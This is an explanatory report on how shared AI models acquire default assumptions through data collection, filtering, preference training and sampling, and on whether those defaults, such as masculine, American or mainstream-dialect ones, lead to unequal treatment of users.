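# Default assumptions in shared AI models: where they come from and whether they lead to unequal treatment of users

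## What a default is and why one model's defaults reach every user

A default is what an AI model assumes or produces when a request does not specify otherwise. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT received a story about a couple who left a 4 per cent tip at a Madrid restaurant, and it answered that they were frugal, on a tight budget or unhappy with the service. A researcher at the University of British Columbia pointed out in The Conversation that diners in Spain need not tip, and that the answer made sense only under the North American custom of tipping 15 to 25 per cent.

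Surveys of diners mostly support the researcher's view. Murcia Today's *Most people in Spain still don't tip regularly* cites TheFork Lab figures showing that one in four Spanish diners always tip, 58% tip occasionally and 15% never do. According to DW, the German broadcaster, a YouGov survey of May 2023 found that the overwhelming majority of restaurant tippers in Spain and six other European countries would leave 5 to 10%, while two-thirds of American tippers added 15% or more. So four per cent is perhaps a little low for a Spaniard who tips at all, and it is almost no evidence of anyone's budget.

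By early 2024, ChatGPT correctly noted that tipping customs differ between cultures when asked whether a tip was appropriate. The researcher could not tell whether this came from more training data (the web is full of tipping guides) or from an OpenAI patch for this one behaviour. Other assumptions remained. When given a story about guests who arrived for dinner at 8:30 p.m., ChatGPT offered reasons why they were late, though the story didn't say what time they were invited for. When asked for a picture of a breakfast, the image generator DALL-E 3 produced pancakes, bacon and eggs. These systems are old now, so the examples show what a default looks like rather than how current models behave.

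### Why every model has defaults

Every request leaves out some details. A user who asks for a story about a doctor has not specified the doctor's sex, name or country, and the story will need at least some of these, so the model has to choose them. It can ask the user first, but then asking is its default, and a user who wanted a quick answer will notice the delay.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this problem underspecification. A prompt, meaning the text that a model receives, omits an essential requirement, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), they listed 20 plausible requirements, left different subsets out of the prompt, and checked whether the answers still met the missing ones. In 41.1% of cases, models met the unstated requirement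 more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather.

The comparison tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced all three and would probably score higher, since o3-mini scored higher than Llama. The spread in scores seems more likely to last than the average, because models guess well when nearly everyone wants the same thing but badly when the answer depends on the circumstances, as it does with tipping customs.

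Users also can't avoid defaults by specifying everything. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as they added more requirements to one prompt. Better models may reduce that drop, but users would still have to know beforehand which assumptions the model was about to make. Few people in Madrid, for example, would think to mention that they don't tip.

### Where defaults come from, and how far they travel

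A model gets its defaults in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict how a piece of text continues, using an enormous collection made up mostly of web pages, books and computer code. If most passages about restaurants in that collection treat 20% as a normal tip, then 20% is a good prediction. The make-up of the text, which leans heavily towards English, is enough to make this American custom the model's initial default without anyone deciding that it is correct.

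A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then ask people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers so that the assistant can learn, through reinforcement learning, to produce high-scoring ones. The tone, length and manners that the judges tended to prefer become part of how the assistant answers when a user has not asked for anything in particular.

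*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, includes GPT-4o-mini's replies to the prompt "What is 44:4" before and after reinforcement learning. Before, a user named Melissa got a reply about a ratio of adults to infants, while a user named Anthony got one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both were told that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. The researchers warn that one pair of answers proves nothing about bias, since a chatbot's replies vary from run to run. But the example shows how much reinforcement learning can change a model's replies.

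The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an operator (the business offering the product) places ahead of every conversation. Yang and colleagues use the example of a travel adviser whose system prompt includes instructions to be friendly, pay attention to the user's interests and not handle bookings, but nothing about visas. When a user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the underlying model's defaults determine whether the answer mentions entry requirements.

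Those habits can change when the model is updated, even if the operator changes nothing. When Yang and colleagues moved their prompts from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, the answers became 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement that they be easy to skim. A finding about one version's defaults may therefore not hold for later versions.

A default that arises in any of these ways is a structural default. It comes from the data, the training or the design of the platform, and it reaches every user without anyone having chosen it for a particular user. Human advisers have defaults too. A Boston waiter may misjudge a Spanish guest, but the next waiter may have lived in Seville, whereas one model carries the same assumption into every conversation where the matter comes up and nothing in the request overrides it. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a company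 statement, reports that OpenAI's products alone reach more than one billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. It presents the fact that one investment in model research supports many products as a strength. Commercially it is, but it also means that all of those products share one set of assumptions.

### Masculine defaults

The idea of a masculine default comes from research on workplaces. In *Masculine Defaults*, the psychologists Cheryan and Markus (2020) asked why the share of women in many American technology companies and science departments stayed low after years of diversity workshops, anonymised CVs and better parental leave. They argued that these reforms had not changed the underlying culture. A culture has a masculine default when it values or rewards characteristics and behaviours associated with the male gender role, or regards them as "standard, normal, neutral, or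 necessary".

Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*, applied the idea to AI and split the definition into three required parts: a cultural context, a masculine trait or behaviour, and a reward for it or at least its acceptance as normal. A behaviour that is more common among men than women is therefore a masculine default only if some setting rewards it or treats it as normal.

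In Cheryan and Markus's case of Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering school in the United States, the context was the computer science department and the trait was prior programming experience, which more men than women bring to college. The reward was the standing that experienced students had in introductory classes, where they often dominated discussion. The department split the introductory course by experience, taught its staff to redirect students who showed off, and sent women to a national conference. Women's share of its computer science degrees rose from 10% in 2006 to 55% in 2016. Because the department changed several things at once, we can't tell from this case how much each change contributed.

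A masculine default can persist even when men and women are treated equally, which makes it awkward to test for in an AI model. If people on a team interrupt women more than men, and the team responds by interrupting men just as often, the difference in treatment disappears. But interrupting is now the accepted way to get a point across, and Cheryan and Markus argue that this suits fewer women because, on average, women practise the style less, and those who adopt it are more likely to meet disapproval. American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, where a rule applies differently to two groups, from disparate impact, where the same rule disadvantages one group more. A model that gives men and women identical answers passes a test for disparate treatment, but its answers may still have a disparate impact.

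Cheryan and Markus add some caveats that computer scientists can easily overlook. Women's and men's traits overlap a great deal and vary more within each gender than between the two. The research behind the American picture of masculinity drew largely on white people from the middle and upper classes. Gender roles also differ by country. In Korea, for example, the male role includes more concern for the community than the female role does.

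They also distinguish privileging masculinity, which is their subject, from privileging men. A language model might privilege men by writing "he" for an engineer whose sex nobody has mentioned, and it might privilege masculinity by treating assertive prose as the mark of a good cover letter. The term "masculine default" in its wide sense covers both, but they need different tests, because counting pronouns will not reveal a preference for assertive prose.

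### Western defaults and "WEIRD" people

A Western default treats the values, customs or writing norms of Western countries as the standard case. Psychology had a similar problem well before chatbots, because researchers published results from mostly Western samples as findings about people in general. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. It cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States.

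A narrow sample of WEIRD people can mislead because they are often outliers, as Henrich and colleagues found when they reviewed comparative studies of visual perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other matters. The researchers also expected a full accounting to reveal many similarities among humans, but argued that a sample this narrow cannot show which traits are shared.

The parallel with AI is close, but a lopsided sample of psychology students is not evidence about what a language model has learned. Finding that out requires tests on models. The Madrid case also suggests being careful with the word "Western", since Spain is a Western country and the assumption that failed there was American.

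### Kinds of harm and kinds of fairness

Not every default does harm, and those that do can harm people in quite different ways. Ziems and colleagues use three categories.

| Type of harm | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system depicts a group in a distorted or demeaning way, or leaves it out | Asked to speak as a member of an underrepresented group, a model produces a caricature |
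| Quality-of-service | A system works less well for some groups of users than for others | A model answers questions less accurately when the user writes in a non-standard dialect |
| Allocational | People get unequal shares of jobs, money, care or other resources | A model used in hiring recommends less prestigious jobs to speakers of a marginalised dialect |

If an assistant works badly for speakers of some dialect, and their jobs come to depend on it, this quality-of-service harm may also lower their wages. Ziems and colleagues say this can happen but don't claim to have found that it has, so it is worth investigating.

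It also matters whom a system treats unfairly. Research on algorithmic fairness developed around third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user first-person fairness. People may well use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, so a test built around screening can miss most ordinary use. Some requests involve both kinds of fairness. If a user named Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily and gets a poor draft, Lakisha has received poor help and Emily may miss out on the job.

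### From data to consequence

The usual argument that defaults lead to unequal treatment runs through five steps:

1. Data: the training text contains more from, or about, some groups than others.
2. Trained model: the model picks up that imbalance and keeps it through post-training.
3. Default output: the imbalance shows in answers to requests that leave the matter open.
4. Different treatment: some users get different or worse answers because of who they are, or seem to be.
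5. Real consequence: someone loses money, time, an opportunity or care.

Each step needs its own evidence, because something can intervene between one step and the next. Post-training, for example, comes between the data and the finished model. Across the models and tasks that Eloundou and colleagues compared, biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. A count of web pages by country or by sex would not have predicted this reduction.

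Measurements taken inside a model have a similar weakness. Teleki and colleagues studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. In one of OpenAI's embedding models, words more typical of men's speech on podcasts had a more stable representation than words more typical of women's. Teleki and colleagues write that this "may result in" better performance for men, then treat the better performance as a fact in the next sentence. They may well be right, but comparing embeddings does not measure how well a product works. Testing the claim would require scoring the answers a product gives to men and women, or to their ways of writing.

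A model can have a skewed default or treat users differently without doing both. A model that makes every unnamed engineer a man does so for female and male users alike. Another model might show no lean in anonymous requests and still answer Mary differently from John. A default can also skip the fourth step, as the interruption example showed. If users in Madrid and Chicago get the same answer about tipping, it is useful in only one of those cities.

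Differences in a model's replies do not show how users are affected. Eloundou and colleagues compared replies to the same requests under different user names, and say outright that they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences. A diner whom ChatGPT takes for a miser may laugh, while someone who gets worse advice on a salary or a symptom may act on it. Finding out which happens requires following people after the conversation ends, however many outputs a study compares. If one group gets less out of an AI product than another, the model's defaults are only one possible cause, because price, access, training at work and what people use the product for could also explain the difference.

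## How collecting and filtering data sets the starting assumptions

Before training a model, developers download a copy of part of the web and discard pages in several passes. They check the language, remove duplicates, score the quality of the writing, and screen out abuse and pornography. They mix the remaining pages with books, code and reference works. The order of the passes varies between developers, and any pass can change whose writing a model learns from, whether or not anyone intended it.

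### Crawling, and who writes the web

The usual starting point for training data is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 downloadable training collections, or corpora. All are mostly English, and Common Crawl supplied more than three quarters of the documents in ten of them. Ziems and colleagues point out that many of the people who wrote those pages don't know their writing is included.

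A crawl rarely records an author's gender, so estimates have to rely on proxies. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020. They combined these figures:

| Source | Share of GPT-3's training text | Assumed share by women | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Average of US patent applications (13%), Wikipedia (9%) and journalism (37%) |
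| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 31% | Women's share of Reddit users |
| Books | 16% | 50% | Recently published books |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Women's share of Wikipedia editors |

Kuntz and Silva stress that estimating women's share of the text took a lot of guesswork. Reddit's users, for instance, chose the links but mostly didn't write the linked pages. The total also depends heavily on the figure for Common Crawl. The estimate would rise to about 37% if all of Common Crawl resembled journalism, and fall to about 20% if it all resembled Wikipedia. Women probably wrote well under half of the text, but the estimate isn't much more precise than that.

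Location is easier to establish, because many websites state it. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page and extracted what the owners wrote about themselves. They could assign a country to 63% of the sites. Most of these were American or British, with India, Canada and Australia next. Three quarters of all the sites belonged to organisations rather than individuals.

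Outsiders can't make even these rough checks on many commercial models. OpenAI gave no details of "dataset construction" in its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Kuntz and Silva also quote the Allen Institute for AI and The Washington Post, which jointly reported that companies don't document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material in it. Deas and colleagues could not obtain the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3. Auditors therefore study open corpora and rebuild filters from published descriptions, some of which are too vague to copy exactly. Their results show what known methods do, but not which methods a closed lab used or whether it corrected for the side effects.

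### Language identification and deduplication

A developer who wants an English corpus runs each page through a language classifier, a small program that scores how likely the page is to be in English. The developer then discards pages that score below a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.5 for Meta's first LLaMA model and 0.99 for Google's C4 corpus, though the two used different classifiers.

Lucy and colleagues ran four such classifiers on one page from each of their websites and simulated removing the lowest-scoring pages. One classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This gap wasn't simply due to pages in Chinese or Japanese, because every page in the sample had already passed a first check for English. Some classifiers labeled the names of products, people and places as foreign text. Other pages did use two languages, so a firm in Taipei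 that prints a Chinese translation beside its English text can have the whole page removed.

Subject matter accounts for part of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a product-and-equipment category that scored badly everywhere. But when the researchers controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four classifiers. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, which counts against the idea that filters favor rich countries. Filtering tends to remove English from places where people use it alongside another language, so a model trained on the rest learns a narrower range of English as normal.

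Deduplication removes repeated text. The web is full of boilerplate such as privacy policies, and without deduplication much of a model's training would be on the same paragraphs. Neither Lucy and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues tested how deduplication affects different groups, and it could raise or lower a group's share of the data. If 200 newspapers carry the same agency story, deduplication keeps only one copy, which reduces the weight of mainstream news. It also reduces a song lyric posted on 200 fan sites to one copy.

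### What a quality filter measures

Developers next use programs to try to separate good writing from bad. The simplest programs apply fixed rules. The rules for DeepMind's Gopher model remove a page if, for example, it is too short, is too repetitive or lacks common words such as "the" and "with".

Other filters learn from examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3:

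1. They gathered reference text that developers presume to be good, in equal amounts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had upvoted.
2. They gathered the same total amount of text at random from Common Crawl.
3. They trained a classifier to tell, from words and short phrases, which of the two piles a text came from.
4. They ran it on new text. The probability that a text belongs with the reference pile is its quality score, and a low score makes a page less likely to enter the training data.

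The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference text, and nobody rates the page for clarity or accuracy at any point. The results therefore depend heavily on what the reference text contains. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian were the two largest sources. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are figures from Christianity and one is Queen Victoria.

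To see whose writing the filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the urban share of the population was 14 points higher. Together, the measured features of the schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

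The filter scored an opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 points higher than one about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about five points. Kuntz and Silva cite research in which women used more pronouns than men on average, so a filter like this could mark down women's writing slightly. That is a guess, because Gururangan and colleagues had no data on the writers' gender.

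The filter's scores also agreed poorly with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues tested several filters on their websites and found that these also favoured certain subjects. They simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that treated all occupations alike would have removed about 10% of the pages from each. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference removed 21% of the pages by wedding planners and 20% of those by people who called themselves "momma". Another, which used Reddit-linked pages as its reference, removed 31% of those by home inspectors. When the researchers kept only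 the top-scoring 10%, the Reddit-based classifier kept 43% of the pages by game developers. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations generally scored slightly higher.

The researchers had predicted that the filters would favour organisations over individuals, because organisations can afford editors, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. One of the English classifiers kept pages by people who called themselves "mummy" at one of the highest rates. The filters do consistently favour some subjects over others, but they do not all push out women's writing.

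These filters date from roughly 2019 to 2023. Developers have since added others, including some that use a language model to rate each page. FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 corpus, keeps only pages of high educational value.

### African American Language in open corpora

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including newer ones, on one variety of English, African American Language. It has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be driving", for example, describes a habit. Many but not all African Americans use it, as do some other people.

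The researchers used a classifier to estimate how much African American Language the open corpora contain. The share ranged from 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, or nine in a million, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, whose makers filtered it only lightly. In RedPajama it was 0.007%. These figures may be too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents from C4 and found features of African American Language in only 45% of those the classifier had labelled with low confidence, and in 23% of those with the highest confidence. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

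A low share of African American Language in the data doesn't prove that filters removed the rest. Someone who speaks it at home may write a website in standard English, and transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

They did find that, on text from RedPajama-v2, 13 of the 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. But the direct comparison has two weaknesses. The African American texts were shorter on average (about 510 words against 785), and some quality filters score short pages lower. The researchers also picked the texts with the same classifier, from the high-confidence range where the native speakers had judged most texts not to be African American Language, so some of what the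 filters rejected was probably junk. Two of the three filters that did not show this pattern used Wikipedia as reference text, so a formal reference corpus does not always produce the expected bias.

The African American Language that remains in the corpora is often unrepresentative. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 documents that did contain features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies imitating the style. At least 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on advertisements and rap will learn a distorted version of how speakers of the dialect make everyday requests, such as asking for help with a tax form.

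### Toxicity filters and word lists

A toxicity filter may be a classifier or a list of banned words. A list removes any page containing one of the words, whatever the context. C4's makers used a list, and Deas and colleagues counted the documents in the corpus with and without it. By their counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language.

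The list also partly worked as its makers intended. The native speakers found a smaller proportion of inappropriate or stereotyped texts after filtering than before. They still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to produce, although they seldom agreed on which ones.

A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at whom the text mentions rather than who wrote it. It ran four published filters over sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary from C4's filtering flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people.

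These percentages count only sentences that at least one filter flagged. For example, the sexual word list caught 99.3% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, but it may remove a smaller share of all writing about Central America.

Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that a filter had flagged. One flagged sentence came from a review that called a lesbian character and a drag queen the most compelling in the story. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the error rate over the whole web could well be lower. Even so, a word list can't distinguish a review from an insult, and this can do the most harm to the people who are insulted most often.

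### How small differences add up

Suppose two groups write 80% and 20% of the raw pages, and a filter keeps 30% of the larger group's pages and 15% of the smaller group's. Out of every 100 raw pages, 24 from the larger group and 3 from the smaller group remain. The smaller group's share drops from 20% to 3 pages out of 27, or about 11%.

In general, if the smaller group starts with a share *s*, and the filter passes a fraction *p* of its pages and a fraction *q* of everyone else's, its new share is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*). For a given *s*, the new share depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*. A laxer filter that passed 60% of the larger group's pages and 30% of the smaller group's would keep twice as much text and still leave the smaller group with 11%. The effects of successive filters compound. In the example, one filter takes the smaller group from one page for every four from the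 larger group to one for every eight, and a second with the same imbalance takes it to one for every sixteen, or about 6% of the total.

None of this shows that the filter made a mistake. A perfect filter would produce the same numbers if the smaller group's pages included twice as many bare product lists. To find out whether it did make a mistake, someone has to read the pages it removed, as the linguistics students did.

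The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how often text from each source appears in training. For GPT-3, OpenAI drew more heavily on the sources it considered better instead of sampling in proportion to size, so some of their text appeared two or three times. Reference text such as Wikipedia set the standard for the filter and also received extra weight in the mix.

Mixing can also increase a smaller group's share. If the developer in the example showed the model the group's three surviving pages twice each, those pages would count as 6 out of 30 and the share would return to 20%, although the model would still be learning from only three different pages.

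### Men as the standard person

The way people use ordinary words can also carry a masculine default, which filters for quality or abuse aren't designed to catch. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022, *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*) tested whether people writing in English on the web use words for people in general more like words for men than words for women. They used word embeddings, which reflect the contexts each word appears in, trained on a 2017 Common Crawl snapshot of 630 billion words. Words that appear in the same contexts have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated words score close to 0. For example, "scientist" and "researcher" score 0.767, while "scientist" and "instead" score 0.036.

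Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "somebody", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average gap was only 0.017 on the similarity scale, but relative to the spread in the scores this is an effect size of 0.465, which psychologists usually call medium. Earlier research found an effect size of 1.24 on the same measure for the association of science with men and the arts with women. The result held when Bailey and colleagues removed words such as "he" and "man", which writers sometimes use to mean anyone, and when they switched to a corpus of biomedical text.

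They also found that words for women were closer to stereotypically female traits, such as "compassionate", than to stereotypically male ones, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. One would expect this if writers treat a man as a person who might have any trait and a woman as a special case.

Counting words would not have revealed this, because words for men were not significantly more common in the snapshot than words for women. However, these embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers, while a modern chatbot interprets a word in its context. The study is therefore good evidence of a pattern in the raw text, but not of what a chatbot writes.

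The results are less clear for text collected for a narrower purpose. In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) studied two datasets for training virtual assistants: MASSIVE, which consists of commands for a voice assistant, and ReDial, in which pairs of people recommend films to each other. They counted words that earlier researchers had classed as masculine or feminine. At first, the results from different word lists conflicted, partly because "kind" was counted as feminine even in "what kind of music".

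After the researchers removed 44 ambiguous words of this sort, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 54 to 12 in MASSIVE and by 1,344 to 1,128 in ReDial. Both kinds of words are rare in these datasets, which contain about 114,000 and 1.4 million words. Of the 54 masculine words in MASSIVE, 25 were "dog".

The simpler measures are more informative. ReDial had 3,501 masculine pronouns and 1,411 feminine ones, a clear masculine lean, though this may reflect the films as much as the people discussing them. MASSIVE had 71 masculine pronouns and 50 feminine ones, a difference too small to rule out chance, and slightly more women's names than men's. The name counts need careful interpretation because the name list included "great" as a man's name, and that word appears 14,330 times in ReDial.

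### Why developers filter anyway

Dropping the filters would not fix these problems, because the raw web contains a great deal of spam, machine-made text and abuse. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared Llama 2 models given further training on Romanian web text, either unfiltered or limited to pages with high educational value. The filtered text consistently produced the better model. This benefits Romanian speakers, whose language has far less training text than English. Filtering can also protect the groups whose text it reduces, as when C4's word list removed caricatures of African American Language. And some people would rather not have a company train a model on their writing at all.

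Developers also choose how strictly to filter. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment in which aggressive use of the GPT-3 filter made a model worse at its tasks. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) built a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text and set the threshold of its web-text classifier extremely low, so that it removed only the noisiest pages. Models trained on this corpus beat models trained on other openly licensed collections. The corpora differed in their sources as well as their filters, so the better results can't be attributed to light filtering, but they show that a developer can filter web text lightly and still get a competitive model.

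A group's share of the text also doesn't determine how a model will treat that group. A rare dialect does not always get worse answers. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused fewer requests when the instructions imitated African American or Singaporean English. More text in a dialect might help a model understand it, but users may not want the model to write in it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

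## How training turns a majority pattern into the standard answer

A model can favor the majority answer more strongly than its training data does. Suppose 60% of stories about engineers in the data continue with "he" and 40% with "she". A model that copied those proportions would write about a woman 40% of the time, but an assistant may write about a man almost every time. The extra uniformity can come from how software picks words from the model's predictions, and from post-training, which changes the predictions.

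### Next-word prediction learns proportions

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It then incurs a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "he" a probability of *q* and "she" the rest, its average penalty on the engineer stories is:

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* is 0.6. A model that put 99% on "he" would have an average penalty of 1.85, because it would be badly wrong 40% of the time. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the proportions in its data and penalises it for exaggerating them.

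Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) proved a general version of this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. As a model's average penalty approaches the lowest possible value, its answers must become about as varied as the data. The researchers measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, for the engineer stories.

They also gave four small models further training on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers repeat in the survey data. With enough training, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out producing more varied solutions than people did, and the same kind of training reduced that variety. Language models therefore don't have to give uniform answers.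 But the guarantee covers only the training data, so a model trained on a narrow range of answers will learn to reproduce that narrow range.

### Sampling sharpens the split

Software writes a reply by picking each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, first adjusts these probabilities. An option with probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*).

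At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 60 to 40. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, or about 69 to 31 after rescaling. At 0.2, the exponent is 5 and the split is about 88 to 12. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the more likely word.

| Temperature | Starting from 60/40 | Starting from 70/30 | Starting from 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 90/10 |
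| 0.5 | 69/31 | 84/16 | 99/1 |
| 0.2 | 88/12 | 98.6/1.4 | 99.998/0.002 |

Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely words altogether. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92%, the software keeps only "he" and can't choose "she" there.

Both settings magnify any lean the model already has, whether toward men or women, so a slight lean in the data can be obvious in the output. A temperature above 1 evens out the odds, but it also makes nonsensical words more likely, which limits how high it can be set.

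### Preference training can sharpen it further

Suppose a developer shows raters two replies to the same request, a brisk email (A) and a warm one (B), and 70% of the raters prefer A. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the chance that A beats B as a function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

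For this to equal 0.7, the gap between the rewards must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn a high average reward. If that were the only aim, the best policy would be to write A every time, since A always scores higher. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to this objective itself. Developers usually counter it by subtracting a second term, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference is typically the same model before this stage of training. The best policy is then:

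new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

If the reference model was equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.2, the odds in favour of A are e^(0.85/0.2), or about 69 to 1. The assistant therefore writes the brisk email about 98.6% of the time, even though 30% of the raters don't prefer it.

The same figure appears in the temperature table for a 70/30 split at 0.2, because when the starting odds are equal, training with a given β has the same effect as sampling from the raters' own split at a temperature equal to β. A β of 1 would preserve the 70/30 split. With β at 0.2, the model would produce A about 73% of the time even if only 55% of raters preferred it.

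*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL term keeps an option's probability above zero if the reference model gave it any probability. But a user who would have preferred B will hardly notice the difference between a 0% and a 1.4% chance of getting it.

Real training differs from this calculation because developers choose different values of β, some drop the KL term, and training stops before it reaches the ideal solution. But two features of the usual method make the problem hard to avoid. A reward model scores one reply at a time, so it can't reward a good mix of replies across many users. Once a developer pools the ratings, the data also look the same whether 30% of people always want B or everyone wants B 30% of the time. One possible response is to train on several groups' preferences separately.

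Raters may also favour conventional text. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which annotators tended to prefer replies to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove this preference.

### Who does the rating

Companies disclose little about their raters. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, note that outsiders have some documentation for open datasets, technical reports and general surveys of crowd workers, but little information about who annotated most preference data. Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and the clients who order the data, rather than the raters, often decide which values the labels should follow.

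Some of the raters are AI models. Olmo 3, a family of models with publicly released training data, learned partly from pairs of replies that a GPT model had judged. Its reasoning version also trained on about 2.3 million example answers written by just two other models. Any tendencies those models had could pass to Olmo without anyone making a new decision to include them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. At the start of each conversation, the participant scored replies from up to four models on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers asked for many conversations about values or controversies, so participants probably disagreed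 more than people would over everyday requests.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Some of these differences are probably noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

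The researchers then simulated letting a small group of Americans choose one model for everyone. When 100 white participants chose instead of a representative 100, the US sample as a whole did at least as well. Non-white participants did worse, which an average satisfaction score would not have shown.

No model could please everyone. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, PRISM's American participants gave it the top score only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. PRISM's participants were a broader group than usual but not representative of the world, since they were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

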